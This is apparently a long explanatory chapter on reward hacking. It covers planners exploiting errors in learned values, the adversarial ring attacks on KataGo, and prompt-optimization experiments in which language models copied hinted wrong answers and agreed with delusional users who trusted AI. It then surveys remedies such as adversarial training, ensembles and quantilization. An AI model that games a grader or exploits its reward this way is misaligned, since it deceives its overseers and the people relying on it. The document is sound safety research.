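In the experiments on language and design, developers chose the learned reward and ran an optimizer against it. A capable agent could run such a search itself by imagining the results of many plans, scoring them with a value function it had learned, and carrying out the highest-scoring plan. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent would exploit the errors in its own values.

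### The argument that planning is a search for errors

Let $m(p)$ be the outcome that an agent predicts for plan $p$, and let $\hat V$ be its learned value function. A planner that considers every possible plan chooses

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \hat V(m(p))$$

A plan can rank highest because it is good, because the agent wrongly predicts a good outcome, or because the value function overrates the outcome. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is that one of these two errors determines which plan ranks highest.

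The number of plans grows quickly with their length. With ten actions at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans. If they were all worthless and the agent's estimates had independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate would be about 9.3. That is only about three times the highest estimate expected among a thousand options, so random noise alone would not make planning very dangerous.

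Errors that follow from how the evaluator works are a bigger concern. Suppose a planner scores plans by how much a group of experts would approve of them. Some possible plans include a message so persuasive, or so confusing, that the experts would approve of anything that came with it. A search of every possible plan would find these and rank them above honest ones.

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the optimizer's curse by shrinking high estimates towards what one expected beforehand. This works if those expectations and the assumed size of the errors are accurate. If they are badly wrong for some plans, a wide enough search will find those plans.

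Sören Mindermann, posting as Sören Mind (2017), connected this argument to adversarial examples in a comment on the website Arbital. If an agent's values depend on high-level features of the world, and a neural network estimates those features, the agent can arrange the world so that the estimates are high. He called this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". The problem requires a high-dimensional input, and he thought this was why simple examples with two normally distributed variables don't go wrong in the same way. He also pointed out that choosing the best of many data points resembles an evolutionary search over inputs, so selecting lucky errors is closely related to searching for adversarial examples.

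But a value function that resisted every small perturbation could still lead a planner to choose a bad outcome. Resistance to adversarial examples usually means that scores stay accurate close to real data, whereas a planner can aim for any outcome it can predict and bring about. The value function would have to meet the much stronger requirement of ranking outcomes correctly across that whole range, or at least never ranking a bad one highest.

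Planning also makes it harder to correct a learned reward in time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent usually reaches unfamiliar situations gradually, and people can correct the reward as it does so. A planner can work out a long series of actions and carry it out without having tried anything similar, so its first attempt could do irreversible harm before anyone corrects the reward.

### Acting on values without maximizing a score

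The main reply to this argument is that it applies only to agents that aim to get the highest possible score from an evaluator. An agent can use evaluations to make decisions without having that aim.

Two robot gardeners might estimate plant health with the same neural network, which happens to rate a certain arrangement of plastic plants above any living garden. One robot searches all plans for the highest predicted rating, so it installs the plastic plants. The other notices that the soil is dry, thinks of watering or adding mulch, and uses the network to choose between them. This second robot would be fooled if it considered plastic plants, but nothing in its planning leads it to consider them. If it learned that the network overrates plastic plants, it would have a reason not to rely on the network for them, because it would expect the error to result in fewer healthy plants.

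The distinction is about how a trained agent makes decisions, and it holds whether or not the evaluator is a physical device the agent could tamper with. The first robot installs plastic plants even if it never touches the network that rates them.

The risk depends heavily on how many plans the agent considers. For best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues showed that the true reward lost to errors grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$. If the second robot draws its ideas from a fixed distribution, considering five instead of one multiplies this bound by about 2.2, and considering $10^{20}$ multiplies it by ten billion.

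One objection is that the second robot can still make serious mistakes. It might read that a chemical speeds up growth, overestimate its ability to use it safely, and kill the garden. Supporters of the reply accept this but argue that an agent that sometimes misjudges a plan is much safer than one that searches for the plans it misjudges most.

Another objection is that an agent with several values might mislead itself. If the robot also liked new equipment, it might describe an expensive purchase to itself in whatever way its concern for plants would rate most highly. People do something similar when they rationalize. Supporters expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice and prevent this, but nobody has built such an agent to test that prediction.

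A third objection is that some evaluators are safe to maximize, such as one that gives a score of 1 to a single approved plan and 0 to everything else. But the designer of that evaluator would have to know the right plan already. People want capable agents to find plans that people could not have written themselves, so the evaluator has to score unfamiliar plans.

This answer also creates a problem for the second robot. If a good plan is very different from anything in its experience, the robot either never considers it or has to trust its evaluation of something unfamiliar. An agent that considers few plans avoids many errors but also misses good options, and its developers may want it to search more widely. The answer is strongest for agents that can do their jobs with familiar kinds of plans.

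It also leaves out the search that happens during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not the agent was aiming for a high score. The language model that learned to fill its replies with apologies did not need to plan anything. An agent with values of the second kind could therefore still have habits that exploit a flaw in the learned reward that trained it.

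### The most face-like image

The same disagreement appears in a simpler dispute about pictures of faces. It began when Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned whether small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replied that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, yet networks trained on photographs almost never generate one. She thought an AI that learned human values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out well.

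Critics answered that the image a network scores as most face-like won't look human. Defenders of the comparison pointed out that image generators don't maximize a face score. They also tried the nearest equivalent for one generator, setting its random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face.

The two sides were describing different calculations. A generator trained on photographs of faces produces images roughly as often as they would occur among such photographs, while a face recognizer estimates the probability that a given image $x$ shows a face. Bayes' rule relates the two:

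$$\log P(x \mid \text{face}) = \log P(x) + \log P(\text{face} \mid x) - \log P(\text{face})$$

The recognizer supplies only the term $\log P(\text{face} \mid x)$. Maximizing it ignores $\log P(x)$, which is very low for images that don't resemble photographs. The search can therefore select a bizarre image over a realistic one that scores slightly lower.

Suppose the recognizer gives an ordinary portrait a probability of 0.99 and a strange pattern 0.9999999, but the pattern is $10^{50}$ times less likely to occur. A generator that correctly combined the recognizer's probability with each image's likelihood of occurring would almost never produce the pattern, but a search for the highest recognizer score would choose it over the portrait.

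Many image generators let users adjust the balance by giving the recognizer's term a weight $w$, so that they favour images with a high value of

$$P(x)\,P(\text{face} \mid x)^{w}$$

In the example, the pattern overtakes the portrait once $w$ exceeds about 11,500. The KL penalty in language model training works similarly: the starting policy corresponds to $P(x)$, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger $w$.

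Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images suggest that the critics were right about recognizers, but Grace's comparison was about learning what faces look like. Generators show that networks can learn this very well without also learning a score that stays accurate when it is maximized.

It is less clear which calculation a capable agent's decisions would resemble. People recognize friends without looking for whatever would most strongly activate the part of the brain that recognizes them, and an image made to do that might look strange to everyone else. But we often want an agent to do better than the examples it learned from. Staying close to typical essays, for example, limits how good an essay can be. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to make natural faces, even with a face recognizer guiding it. Planning something nobody has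 done before could pose the same problem, because typical plans would be a poor guide.

### What happened when programs attacked superhuman Go players

Go is a test case for strong search with a learned evaluation. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to look ahead, and each position it examines counts as one visit. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and with a few thousand visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

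Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. This adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights, and it could play only legal moves. Its first successful strategy led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Adding a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this strategy completely.

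The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that such rings rarely occur in human games, but a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy. One of the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

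Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the original adversary. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% when it used a million and 72% when it used ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions in which the attack was under way, and later increased the share. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network,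 which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
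| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversaries differed from one program to the next, so the table doesn't give a precise ranking of the defences. For instance, an adversary trained with less compute against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

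Each defended program had learned to beat the attacks used in its training. New adversaries succeeded by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, though people found these variations no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture. The adversary using this exploit won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

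The ring positions don't fit neatly into either account of where a learned reward fails. They are far from the training data because they were very rare in it. But the evaluation didn't keep rising as the positions became stranger, and it couldn't have risen much, since a chance of winning can't exceed 100%. The ring positions also involve a local failure. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. A human player would see that the stone mattered a great deal, but the evaluation by KataGo's network changed too little between the two positions, as when a reward model barely lowers its score after a false assumption enters a proof.

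Go is also only a partial test of whether a planner exploits its own values. KataGo searched hard for positions it rated highly, yet it needed an opponent to lead it into the rings. One reason may be that its evaluation was capped, so an overrated ring could not score much higher than an ordinary winning position and KataGo had little to gain by seeking one out. KataGo had also trained on positions that its own search reached, and the result of each practice game corrected its evaluation of them. An agent would lack the first protection if its values had no upper limit, and the second if nobody could score the outcomes of its plans afterwards.

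The results are more discouraging for proposals that set a planner against an evaluator and rely on the evaluator to withstand the planner's attempts to exploit it. In Go, the attacker won by learning to exploit the defender's particular mistakes, even though the defender was far better at the game, the rules are exact, and every game has a clear winner.

### Exploits that fit in a sentence

Language models can also look for a grader's mistakes by reasoning about the grader. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this by optimizing a model's instructions instead of its weights. One language model performed a task, while a stronger one read the answers and their scores, then rewrote the first model's instructions to raise the score. The method kept the rewrites that worked and repeated the process.

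The experiments used three tasks in which the score could reward bad behaviour. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and only the hinted answer earned the reward. The second rewarded agreeing with a user's delusional belief if past conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically, and giving a sensible reply otherwise.

The third task asked for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, followed by a list of possible flaws in the answer. A language model graded the chain after reading the whole reply. The grader was more likely to reject the chain if the reply listed a flaw, so the model answering the task could score higher by not listing any.

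The optimized instructions usually described the exploit explicitly. One set told the model to look for an answer in the question's hidden data and copy it, and another told it to pick any option marked with a black square. The table gives results for three of the highest-scoring prompts.

| What the instructions exploited | Optimized reward | True reward | How often the model used the exploit when it could |
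|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in the question's metadata | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| A black square beside an option | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
| The user's trust in AI | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |

In the first two rows, the optimized reward exceeds the true reward by 0.50. We would expect this gap if the model gave the hinted wrong answer to nearly all of the questions with hints, which make up half the set, and answered the rest normally.

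Removing the sentences that described an exploit made the model use it less and raised its true reward, so those sentences at least partly caused the behaviour. Models trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning also learned exploits, but the exploits appeared less consistently in their written reasoning. For example, a model that agreed with trusting users and corrected skeptical ones rarely explained why it treated them differently.

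These exploits look like a third kind of failure, in which an ordinary strategy gets the wrong score. The reply "Answer: B" is a normal but false answer to a multiple-choice question. It is neither a carefully altered version of a good answer nor unlike anything the grader has seen, so smoothing the score or penalizing unfamiliar replies would not help. The same failure occurred when a process reward model gave full marks to a one-sentence reply because it contained no mathematics that could be wrong.

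The word-chain exploit is more like a failure near the training data. Answers that admit flaws probably do tend to be worse, so a grader has some reason to mark them down. But deleting the few sentences that admit flaws then raises the score without improving the chain. In the first task, by contrast, Biddulph and Carroll deliberately made the reward wrong, so the result shows how optimization uses such a flaw but not how often real graders have one.

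The readable instructions are not evidence that all exploits are readable. The method uses a language model to write instructions in ordinary language, so it was very unlikely to find the kind of gibberish that fooled reward models in other searches. Biddulph and Carroll also chose exploits simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning, and note that other methods can produce effective prompts that people can't understand.

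A capable agent can nevertheless find an exploit more easily if it can be described in a sentence. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare strategy only after the policy tries it by chance, whereas an agent that understands the grader can think of the strategy and use it at once. In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as prompt optimization, although it often reached a higher final score. Similarly, finding the ring attack in Go took a great deal of computation, but people could then learn it from a description.

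The models that rewrote the instructions seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to the models' safety training. In most experiments, they therefore explicitly told the models to search for weaknesses in the reward. The models' reluctance supports the view that an agent can understand an evaluator's errors without aiming to exploit them, but only weakly, because a single added instruction was enough to change their behaviour.

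## Which remedies work against which failure

Most remedies for overrated inputs target one of the two failures. Some change the learned reward, either by correcting it close to its training data or by lowering its scores far from that data. Others leave the reward unchanged and limit the search. A remedy for one failure sometimes helps against the other, depending on what caused the error.

### Training on small edits

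The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which alters the training inputs on purpose and penalizes the model for misjudging them. Tamber and colleagues adapted it to reward models. In one version, they made a single edit to each training reply $x$ and added a penalty if the edited reply $x'$ scored higher than the original:

$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; \hat r(x') - \hat r(x)\big)^2$$

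Another version slightly shifted the token embeddings in the direction that most increased the training loss. A combined method used these shifts along with several kinds of edits, including inserting unrelated sentences. The table shows how often each of three attacks made a worse reply score higher than a better one within 512 steps, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Training method | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps |
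|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) |
| Equal scores for paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) |
| Combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) |

The combined method nearly tripled the number of steps the first two attacks needed and barely changed the reward model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks (63.3% before, 62.9% after). But it protected much less against plausible word swaps, which were not part of its training. Training the model to score paraphrases equally helped least, although it targets near optima most directly.

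Tamber and colleagues also trained language models against these reward models. Policies trained against the combined version stayed closer to their starting policy. With the stronger of two KL penalties, a language model judge preferred these policies' replies 46% of the time and the ordinary policies' replies 40% of the time, with ties in the rest. We would expect a small gain like this if near optima mostly waste optimization instead of producing terrible replies.

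### Training on replies that a policy finds

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched more widely. Instead of editing existing replies, they trained a policy to write replies that a target reward model $\hat r_1$ scores highly and a second reward model $\hat r_2$ scores badly. The policy's own reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \hat r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, \hat r_2(x,y) & \text{if } \hat r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ \hat r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

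The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary replies to the prompt $x$, and $C$ is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the policy got the most reward from replies that the second model scored very low.

The researchers used this method to attack three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed that it worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated replies without punctuation. Removing punctuation is a small change to a normal reply, while a long passage of gibberish is a large one, so the attack finds errors both close to the training data and far from it.

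In a separate test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward. An attack counted as a strict success if the target model rated the reply above average while the large model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The trained policy succeeded every time on new prompts, while swapping words for synonyms never succeeded, even with many attempts per reply. This supports the earlier argument that a small change can mislead a reward model but usually can't turn a decent reply into a terrible one.

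To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons to its training data without collecting new human labels. Each comparison paired an ordinary reply, marked as better, with a successful attack, marked as worse. They then retrained the model from scratch, attacked it again, and added the new attacks to the data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delayed the point at which further optimization became harmful. The whole process used three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

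The attack failed after two rounds, but exploits may have remained. In Go, programs that had learned to beat known attacks still lost to new ones. The method also searches for replies on which two reward models disagree, so it can miss errors they share. If both overrate long replies, for example, the search doesn't favor long replies as attacks.

Developers can sometimes remove a known flaw without retraining. *HARVE* (2026) compares good replies with matched exploiting ones to find the directions in the reward model's features that separate them. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the method replaces the final weight vector $w$ with

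$$w' = w - U U^\top w$$

Moving the features along any of those directions then leaves the score unchanged. Across eight reward models, this method improved resistance to exploits more than fine-tuning did and preserved general accuracy. But it needs examples of the exploits, so it has no direct effect on flaws that nobody has found.

### Whether robustness near the data extends further

Adversarial training directly constrains the score only near the training data, but experiments with images suggest that its effects can reach further. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained classifiers to minimize the worst loss $\mathcal L$ within a small distance of each image:

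$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\phi(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

They then used gradient ascent to raise the score for a chosen class, much as earlier researchers had done to produce fooling images. The search started from random images with the same average and covariance as photographs of the class. With these classifiers, it produced recognizable animals and objects.

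A likely explanation is that adversarial training removes the steep directions that fragile features create. The score then rises mainly when the image gains features that people can see, so many optimization steps can turn noise into a picture of a dog.

Santurkar and colleagues' images had an Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels varied images confidently, of 259, compared with 233 for the best image generator of the time and 332 for real photographs. But their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of images differs from real ones, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for the generator's. The researchers suggested that their Inception Score was so high partly because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which can also fool the classifier used to compute it.

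The search also stayed within a fixed distance of its starting points, which already resembled the class statistically. The experiment therefore doesn't show where an unlimited search would end.

Later work found similar effects in other networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reproduced the result with CLIP, a network that matches images to text. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that use a model's gradients to reconstruct what it has learned about a person's appearance. The gradients of more robust models generally looked more recognizable.

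*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes why near and far errors might decrease together. It considers the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a concept. If this set has far more dimensions than the set a person would choose, it contains vast numbers of meaningless images and also passes close to almost every ordinary image. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets.

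However, adversarial robustness does not always stop a network from overrating strange inputs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes earlier experiments that searched for images that two robust networks would classify differently. The images were often unrecognizable to people, and since the networks disagreed about them, at least one network must have been wrong.

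A robust feature can also be the wrong one. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one kind of robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, it relied on the background instead of the animals. Editing a horse photo to raise this classifier's zebra score would then change the background without adding stripes to the horse.

Adversarial training therefore helps a learned reward far from its data if fragile patterns caused the error there, but not if the reward model learned a wrong trend. In the earlier example, where the data stop at the peak, the score rises by 0.5 per unit beyond $x = 1$. A change of 0.01 in $x$ moves the score by only 0.005, so the network is already robust to small changes, but a search that follows the slope still ends where the true reward is very low.

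### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each input with several reward models, usually fitted to the same comparisons from different random starting points. The optimizer can maximize the lowest of their scores, or their average $\bar r(x)$ minus a multiple of their standard deviation $s(x)$:

$$\bar r(x) - \lambda\, s(x)$$

Combining scores from several reward models reduces errors that the models don't share, whether near the training data or far from it. Suppose one of five models overrates a phrase by 6 points and the other four score it correctly. Averaging reduces the gain to 1.2 points, and taking the lowest score removes it. If all five overrate the phrase by 6, their standard deviation is zero and the full gain remains.

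Ensemble members are likely to share errors that come from patterns or trends in the comparisons, but not the quirks of one network or slopes that the data don't determine. Even when members disagree about a slope, the penalty for disagreement may be too weak. If the slopes of five models average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, subtracting one standard deviation leaves a score that still rises by 0.3 per unit. The score falls only if $\lambda$, the number of standard deviations subtracted, is above 2.5.

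*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes experiments in which Coste and colleagues tested both kinds of ensemble in Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up, where the ensembles reduced overoptimization. But developers must train several reward models and run them all during optimization. Bukharin and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, ensembles slowed the exploitation of reward models but didn't prevent it. In their own gold-model experiments, adversarial training did at least as well as averaging an ensemble or penalizing disagreement among its models.

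They also measured how disagreement between two reward models correlates with the gold score. There was almost no correlation among ordinary replies (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the replies from their attack (−0.70). A penalty on disagreement therefore adds noise to the ranking of ordinary replies but helps detect replies like those from the attack.

An optimizer can also search for a reply that every member of the ensemble scores too highly. This is harder than exploiting one model's errors, but the search selects for errors the members share. More diverse members would share fewer errors, though members trained on the same raters' judgments may all reproduce those raters' mistakes.

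### Lowering the score around noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy for the high confidence of ReLU classifiers far from their data. The simpler version mixes noise images into the training data and penalizes confident predictions on them. Their full method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also searches around each noise image $z$ for the nearby image $u$ that makes the network most confident, and penalizes the confidence there:

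$$\text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

Here $p_k(u)$ is the network's confidence that $u$ belongs to class $k$, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the images in each training step were noise.

Training on plain noise lowered the average confidence on new noise to the level of a random guess, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. The table shows average confidence on two harder kinds of image, optimized noise and adversarial examples made from test images.

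| Training images | Optimized noise: normal training | Trained on plain noise | ACET | Adversarial examples: normal training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 10% | 16% | 100% | 85% |
| House numbers | 100% | 95% | 10% | 100% | 37% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 100% | 99% | 11% | 100% | 63% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 100% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 86% |

On three of the four datasets, training on plain noise gave almost no protection against a search, while ACET protected against it with little change in accuracy on the original task. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, although it does not train on them. A remedy for far errors can therefore help somewhat against near ones, perhaps because adversarial images are unlikely under the training distribution.

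ACET gave less protection on other unfamiliar inputs. The network for ten classes of photographs was still 76% confident on average when shown photographs from the set with 100 classes, the same as before ACET. Very distant inputs also remained a problem, because the network is still piecewise linear. Multiplying random noise by about 45 made the ten-class network 99.9% confident, compared with a factor of about 8 after normal training. ACET left the factor for the 100-class network unchanged at 9.9.

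A similar method for reward models would add gibberish to the training comparisons as the worse reply. Random gibberish would probably do little, because leading reward models already score it low. The image results suggest using gibberish optimized through search instead. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for future work but did not test it.

### Making the score turn down

Unlike ACET, a change to the network's last layer can guarantee low confidence at every distance. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The scores of the ordinary classes are weighted sums of the network's last features $h(x)$, while the score of the extra class is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights. As the features of a ReLU network grow along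 a ray, their squares grow faster, so the extra class eventually has the highest score in almost every direction.

Developers could adapt this to a learned reward by subtracting the squares:

$$\hat r(x) = w \cdot h(x) + c - u \sum_j h_j(x)^2$$

Any $u$ above zero keeps the score from growing without limit, but the strength of the penalty determines where the score is highest. In the earlier two-unit example, if $u$ is 0.1, the highest score is at $x = 1.5$, where the true reward is 0.75. If $u$ is 0.01, the highest score is at $x = 12.75$, where the true reward is about −137.

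This penalty would not work in a network that normalizes its final features, because their squares always add up to about the same number. It would subtract the same amount from every input's reward and leave the ranking unchanged.

Limiting the size of the score is a weaker remedy. Layer normalization gives the score a ceiling, but the highest-scoring input can still be far from the data. A hard cap has a similar weakness. If the example network's score is capped at 1, every $x$ from 1 upward has the same score. An optimizer that starts in the data can't raise the score by going past $x = 1$, but one that has already reached $x = 10$ can't raise it by returning.

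### Penalizing unfamiliar inputs

A more direct approach uses a separate detector to measure how unfamiliar an input is, then subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with unfamiliarity. The detector could be Yu, Wu and Block's familiarity network or Miao and colleagues' distance between features. If the score rises by $b$ per unit of distance, the penalty has to rise by more than $b$ per unit to keep the optimizer near the data.

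Such penalties do little against optima near the training data, because most detectors don't flag an extra apology or "therefore" as unusual. They also discourage good but unusual inputs, a serious drawback in design problems, where the aim is to find something better than anything in the data.

The detector is also a learned model, so an optimizer can exploit its errors too. The classifiers for aircraft wings became less reliable on some optimized designs. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a detector alongside an attacker. The attacker searches for replies that exploit a fixed reward model, and the detector learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal features. A detector trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. Because the detector learns from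 exploits instead of measuring distance, it could in principle also catch exploits close to the reward model's training data, if the attacker finds them.

### Choosing at random from the best

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search itself. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of what the starting policy $\pi_0$ would write, instead of choosing the highest-scoring reply. To use the top 1%, for example, it could draw 1,000 replies, rank them by the learned reward and pick one of the best ten at random.

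Each reply in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and all other replies become impossible. Now let $c(y)$ be any harm that a reply could do, as long as it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y \in \text{top } q} \pi_0(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

Sampling from the top 1% therefore raises the expected harm at most a hundredfold. If the starting policy would delete someone's files once in a million tasks, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The guarantee holds however wrong the learned reward is, and it doesn't require measuring the harm. It covers errors both near the training data and far from it, because it depends only on how often the starting policy produces them.

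Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no reply more than $n$ times as likely. A KL penalty sets no such limit, and in the heavy-tailed example a policy made replies with extreme scores ten million times as common at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer using the top 1% could make them at most a hundred times as common.

The guarantee is useful only if harmful replies are rare to begin with. If the starting policy deletes files in one task out of 50, a guarantee that allows a hundredfold increase doesn't rule out deletion in every task. In Wahi's example with five replies, sampling from the top 20% raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.79 when the flaw is rare. When the flaw is common, the overrated reply has the highest score and makes up half of what the model writes, so it fills the top 20% and the average true reward is zero.

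Sampling from a smaller top fraction can lower the true reward. With the rare flaw, sampling from the top 1% gives a true reward of only 0.25, because the two overrated replies make up that entire 1%. Developers need a fraction much larger than the share of overrated replies, but they usually don't know that share.

The limit also multiplies with each decision. If an agent makes three decisions and chooses each from its top 1%, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely as under the starting policy. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the limit at a hundred times, but the starting policy must then be able to produce good whole plans, because a quantilizer can't make a plan common if that policy almost never proposes it.

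### Retraining with fresh labels

Developers can also keep collecting human judgments as the policy changes. People compare the policy's latest replies, developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, and optimization continues against the new version. This adds data in the region the policy has moved into. In the example, a single measurement at $x = 1.5$ was enough to turn the network's slope downward.

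Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the total true reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

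Retraining therefore adds $\beta\, d \log k$. The benefit is largest when $\beta$ is large, that is, when the reward model breaks down quickly as the policy moves away. Retraining does not change the part of the loss that appears in $\alpha$, such as the effect of random noise.

The formula also implies that with $k$ rounds, the policy can go $k$ times as far before the true reward peaks, and the peak is $k$ times as high. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the true reward peaks at 2.7 at a distance of $d = 2.7$ for one round, and both values rise to 10.9 for four rounds. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at the peak rises sixteenfold, from about 7 nats to 118.

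These gains can't continue forever. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the curve probably doesn't hold over very short distances. They did not test repeated retraining, but they found that new data helps more than further training on old data. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons was substantially better.

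Fresh labels can correct errors both near the training data and far from it. They can also correct the scores of ordinary replies, such as a false answer that the grader accepts. But raters must see the exploit and recognize it as bad. If they rate it as highly as the reward model does, new labels will reinforce it.

### Whether repeated feedback makes robustness unnecessary

Most plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR AI argued that these helpers will probably remain exploitable. It rated the risk as high when a system trains against a learned reward, because training then directly favours exploiting the helper. Human feedback can correct some exploits, but the system may find new ones faster than people can respond. FAR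 AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve this problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

Critics replied that a reward model only has to be accurate on what the current policy is likely to write until the next round of feedback, not withstand every possible attack. When the policy finds an exploit, raters see it in the replies and mark it down. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive because it needs more labels, but it doesn't make the result unsafe. The critics also expected larger models to need fewer labels, and thought most exploits would just make a product worse, which would give companies a reason to fix them early.

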